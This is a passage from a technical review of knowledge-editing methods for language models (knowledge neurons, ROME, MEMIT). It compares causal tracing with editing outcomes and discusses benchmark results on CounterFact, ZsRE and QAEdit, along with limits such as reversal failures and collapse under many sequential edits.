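| Error injection (the usual task) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

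They ran these tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The edited layer now explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing, but even there, ignoring the traces and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

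One explanation, Hase and colleagues suggest, is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a strong enough addition at one layer may override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the middle layers and cite evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers barely alters its behavior. Hase and colleagues, however, cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they would be surprised if their own explanation proved correct.

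They credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, and they accept that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Tracing therefore helped identify which token to edit at, though it was a poor guide to the layer. The token result is based only on averages, however, and they note that testing individual facts would give stronger evidence.

### Interventions as evidence for knowledge neurons

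Hase and colleagues list the knowledge neurons paper among many studies that check where information is located in a model by intervening there. In their view, causal tracing shows where a model carries information, while editing shows where a change is effective. If these are different questions, a successful edit adds no evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location.

The objection applies more strongly to Dai's KN edit than to the experiments that set neurons to zero. Setting a neuron to zero adds nothing new to the model, so a fall in the answer's probability does show that the neuron was contributing. The KN edit writes a new vector into the network, which could override a fact held elsewhere. But Hase and colleagues edited whole layers in GPT models, so they didn't test whether attribution scores predict the best neurons to edit in BERT.

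Dai and colleagues compare their edit with the same edit to random neurons. A weakness of this control is that random neurons are usually close to inactive, and the edit's effect is proportional to the chosen neurons' activations under the rank-one formula. Editing random neurons would therefore change very little, regardless of where the fact was stored. A fairer control would use neurons that are just as active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

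### How editors choose layers now

Causal tracing remains the usual way to choose a layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, call it a "widely adopted standard", though they argue for replacing it. Kwon and colleagues traced 100 prompts in each of their models and edited the six consecutive layers with the largest total effect. These were layers 9–14 in OLMo-2, 3–8 in Llama-3.1 and 12–17 in Qwen3-8B. Only 41 prompts gave a usable trace in Qwen3-8B, because in the rest the noise had too little effect on the correct answer.

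Some researchers don't rely on tracing alone. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used traces to choose layers 3–10 of Gemma-2-2B and also compared eight candidate ranges by editing 1,000 facts in each. They list Hase and colleagues' finding as a limitation of their method.

Datta and colleagues instead tested finding one good layer by trial and error and using it for every fact. On a set of biographical facts, GPT-2 XL reached an average rewrite accuracy of 0.890 when each fact was edited at its own best layer. The best single layer reached 0.826, and the layer chosen by tracing reached only 0.689. The single layer had an advantage because the researchers picked it using the same facts they tested it on, but they found that layers picked on other datasets also worked well. To avoid the trial edits, they propose scoring layers by gradients for the old and new answers. The knowledge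 neurons method also uses gradients, but to choose neurons for one fact rather than a layer for a whole dataset.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited at the token that causal tracing identified but chose the layers by measuring how well edits worked. Their models generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps and, like BERT, use the words on both sides of a blank. Tracing still found an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token, and edits also worked best at that token. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly.

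This result also bears on the difference between BERT and GPT. A model doesn't have to read from left to right to have an important site at the subject's name. BERT may have one too, at a position that Dai's method didn't cover.

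## Testing the edit: generalization and specificity

### Dai's tests in BERT

Dai and colleagues tested the KN edit on ten facts for each relation, or about 340 in all. BERT already answered correctly for every fact, and the researchers chose each new answer at random from those of the same type, such as another city. After the edit, BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended answer in 34.4%. In about one case in seven, the answer changed but not to the intended one. The same edit to random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one. The researchers didn't score reworded prompts separately, so their results can't distinguish efficacy from generalization.

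Dai and colleagues tested specificity by measuring perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so higher values are worse. Even editing random neurons raised perplexity by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on prompts with other relations, although that edit rarely changed the answer it was aimed at. The researchers judge that editing the knowledge neurons did little harm to other facts.

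They also tried to erase four relations that often involve personal information.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

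The edit mostly damages the intended relation, but the percentages make the erasure look more thorough than it is. BERT's perplexity on places of birth was 1,450 before the edit, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability below 0.1%, so there was little to erase. On citizenship, where BERT did best, the typical probability fell only from about 3.6% to 2.6%. The two case studies succeed as a proof of concept because they show that a few neurons give some control over BERT's answers, though not reliably.

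### Scoring edits on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to make the test harder. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to insert, two reworded prompts and ten prompts about similar subjects. For the Eiffel Tower, the similar subjects are other places in Paris, such as the Louvre, because they are the subjects an imprecise edit is most likely to affect by mistake.

The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share for the reworded prompts. The neighborhood score reverses the comparison: for the Louvre, "Paris" should still be more probable than "Rome". The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which for the KN edit in GPT-2 XL is

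$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{28.7}+\frac{1}{28.0}+\frac{1}{72.9}} = \frac{3}{0.0348+0.0357+0.0137} \approx 35.6$$

An ordinary average would be 43.2. The harmonic mean stays closer to the weakest scores, so a method that fails to make its edits can't score well just by leaving the neighbors unchanged.

The table gives the results for 7,500 records in GPT-2 XL. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the text the model generates, so it falls when the text becomes repetitive.

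| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 | 626.6 |
| KN edit | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 | 570.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 | 607.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 621.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 621.9 |

The unedited model scores 22.2 on efficacy because it already gives some of the false answers a higher probability than the true ones. The KN edit raised efficacy by only 6.5 points and lowered the score on neighboring subjects by 5.2, while ROME raised efficacy by 77.8 points and lowered the neighborhood score by 2.7. The KN edit's respectable neighborhood score therefore mostly reflects how few answers of any kind it changed. After the KN edit, the old answer was still 3.4 percentage points more probable than the new one on average.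 Still, the edit lowered fluency by 56 points.

Fine-tuning here means training one MLP layer on the new fact. It generalizes well when there is no limit on how far each weight may move, but it also changes the answers for most neighboring subjects. Adding a limit preserves those answers, but the edit then often fails when the prompt is reworded. The trade-off was sharper in GPT-J, where unconstrained fine-tuning scored 96.6 on paraphrases and 10.3 on neighbors, while ROME scored 99.1 and 78.9.

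These results depend heavily on the choice of neighbors. Meng and colleagues also used ZsRE, an older set of questions and answers that tests specificity with a random unrelated fact. The unedited model scored 24.2 on that test and every editor they tried scored between 23.2 and 24.9, so unconstrained fine-tuning looked almost harmless by this measure.

### Was the comparison fair?

Meng and colleagues did less to prepare the KN edit than the other methods. They chose ROME's layer by tracing GPT-2 XL itself, searched for the best layer for fine-tuning, and trained versions of two other editors on CounterFact data. For the KN edit, they kept EleutherAI's default settings, which narrow the neurons down to about 1,000 and then to roughly ten or fewer, and they didn't run it on GPT-J.

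CounterFact's scoring, however, is easier than Dai's. Dai's success rate requires the new answer to rank first among all words, while CounterFact only requires it to rank above the old answer. The KN edit scored 34.4% in BERT by the stricter rule and 28.7% in GPT-2 XL by the looser one, where the unedited model already scored 22.2%. The drop in performance from BERT to GPT-2 XL is therefore much larger than the two percentages suggest. This is good evidence that the default KN edit doesn't work in GPT-2 XL, but it doesn't show how well a tuned version would do.

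In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran their own comparison on GPT-J and T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model with separate parts for reading and writing text. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer became the model's top answer. Locality, their term for specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts whose answer stays the same. The KN edit scored as follows:

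| Model and dataset | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, ZsRE | 22.51 | 22.70 | 16.43 |
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 47.86 | 46.78 | 57.10 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1.66 | 1.38 | 58.28 |

ROME's reliability in GPT-J was 99.18 on ZsRE and 99.80 on CounterFact. The KN edit's last row is the most damaging. The edit produced the new answer in fewer than 2% of cases but changed over 40% of the answers it should have left alone, so the problem was not merely that it was too weak.

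Generalization is almost as high as reliability in every row, so a KN edit that works on one wording tends to work on others. This more favorable result is what Dai's filter across wordings should produce. At least in T5-XL, it could also arise because the edit pushes the new answer into many unrelated prompts, and so into the reworded ones too.

*EasyEdit* (2023), which describes the software library where Yao and colleagues published their code, gives another result for ZsRE, with a reliability of 28.95 for the KN edit and 92.45 for ROME. The paper suggests that the KN edit may suit smaller models, or may be more useful for attributing knowledge than for editing it. Size can't be the only factor, though, because T5-XL and GPT-J also differ in architecture, and the part of T5-XL that reads the prompt uses context on both sides of a word, as BERT does.

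ROME also works poorly on some other models. Yao and colleagues couldn't edit T5-XL with it, and in OPT-13B its reliability was only 22.23 on ZsRE and 36.85 on CounterFact. They attribute the OPT-13B results to the matrix that ROME has to invert, which has no inverse in that model. In the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, ROME scored above 99 on both datasets.

### Reversals, synonyms and consequences

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction only. Changing the city a model gives for the Space Needle doesn't change the landmark it gives for Seattle. For 50 facts, they also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency scores, 621.9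 and 621.4, did not show this difference.

Niu and colleagues tested whether edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B also hold in reverse, using two relations, "capital" and "capital of". If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also say that Canada is the country whose capital is Rome. ROME's reliability on the original prompts was between 96.37% and 100%, but the reversed fact held in only 23.71% to 33.64% of cases. In one example, the edited GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

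ROME's formula predicts this failure. The key comes from the activations at "Canada", so the edit should have little effect on a prompt whose subject is Rome. Niu and colleagues take the result as further evidence against calling the edited associations knowledge. Someone could reply that a model may store each direction separately, as Meng and colleagues believe. ROME would then have changed one stored fact and correctly left the other unchanged. This reply is consistent with the account of storage, but it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by knowing a fact.

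The synonym test changed a person's field of work and then checked whether the model gave the matching occupation. For example, after an edit that changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should call him a linguist. ROME passed in 52.35% and 58.36% of cases in the two models. Both prompts have the same subject, so the edited layer should receive a similar key. The failures therefore suggest that ROME's optimized value often encodes a particular word more than the fact behind it.

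An edit can also fail when the prompt uses a synonym for the subject. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The synonym produces different activations, which may not match the edited key.

Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-J using a measure called portability. After a ROME edit, the model's answers matched the new fact in 37.42% of cases when the question used another name for the subject and in 46.42% when it reversed the relation. The researchers also tested whether the model's answers reflected the consequences of an edit. For example, after an edit changing Watts Humphrey's university to the University of Michigan, the model should answer that he lived in Ann Arbor as a student. ROME passed 50.91% of these tests.

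For comparison, they tried IKE, which leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt with some examples. It scored 88.77% with other names and 92.96% on reversals, so GPT-J can handle both when the fact is in the prompt. On consequences, IKE scored only 55.38%. ROME's problems with names and reversals therefore have much to do with how it stores the fact, while its failures on consequences may be due more to GPT-J's limits.

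### Letting the model answer freely

All these scores depend on how the researchers collect an answer. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked who the photographer Grete Stern married. Many tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. The model then gets credit for the end of the name even if it would never have started the name correctly. These tests also cut the output to the length of the right answer, which hides any errors the model would have added afterward.

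Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed both aids. They let each edited model write until it stopped naturally, put instructions before the question, and had another language model judge the answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 real questions, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. The table shows the reliability of a corrected version of ROME, in percent.

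| Model | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, free answer | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7b | 96.5 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |

ROME did better on QAEdit than some newer methods. The six editors tested on Llama-2-7b-chat had an average success rate of 38.5%, and only a form of fine-tuning, at 61.1%, did better than ROME. WISE and GRACE, which add new components to the model and leave its original weights unchanged, scored 21.6% and 1.2%.

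Part of the drop occurred because models edited with WISE and GRACE often gave the right answer and then went on to write something false, which the judge counted as a failure. This is a defect in a system that answers questions, but it doesn't mean the edit failed to insert the fact. The instructions before the question mattered less for ROME. When Yang and colleagues added them and kept the rest of the usual test, ROME's reliability in Llama-3-8b fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

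### Many edits in a row

A model in use would need many successive corrections, and ROME fails badly at this. Yao and colleagues found that it worked well for ten successive edits but had deteriorated by 100. Yang and colleagues report that the average success rate of current editing methods fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits when the models answered freely.

The formula suggests two reasons. ROME doesn't update the matrix $C$ between edits, so keys from earlier edits get no special protection from later ones. Two edits to the same subject interfere even more, because they use nearly the same key and the second edit replaces the whole vector that the layer returns for it. If someone changes the Eiffel Tower's city and then its architect, ROME's objective for the second edit has no term for preserving the new city.

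CounterFact's scoring can hide the resulting collapse. In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), ROME's efficacy in Llama 3 after a series of edits was 64.40 on CounterFact but 2.01 on ZsRE. CounterFact compares only two answers, so a model that has lost all its knowledge could still score around 50 by chance. Such a model would score close to zero on ZsRE, which usually requires the model to rank the right answer first.

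The harm extends beyond the edited facts. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-1 on general language tasks as KN or ROME edits accumulated, and found that the edits harmed performance. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports damage from both ROME and MEMIT.

MEMIT works better when all the edits are made at once. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it maintained its reliability and generalization with up to 1,000 simultaneous edits, though its locality had declined by then. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) compares its method with MEMIT at up to 4,096 edits. The method adds a neuron to an MLP layer and generates that neuron's weights as needed.

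Researchers who work on editing don't regard the problem as solved. Yao, Chen and colleagues, in *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, praise the results on several benchmarks but describe the field as "still in its infancy". ROME is still competitive for a single correction four years after its publication, but it isn't reliable enough to keep a model up to date through hundreds of successive edits.
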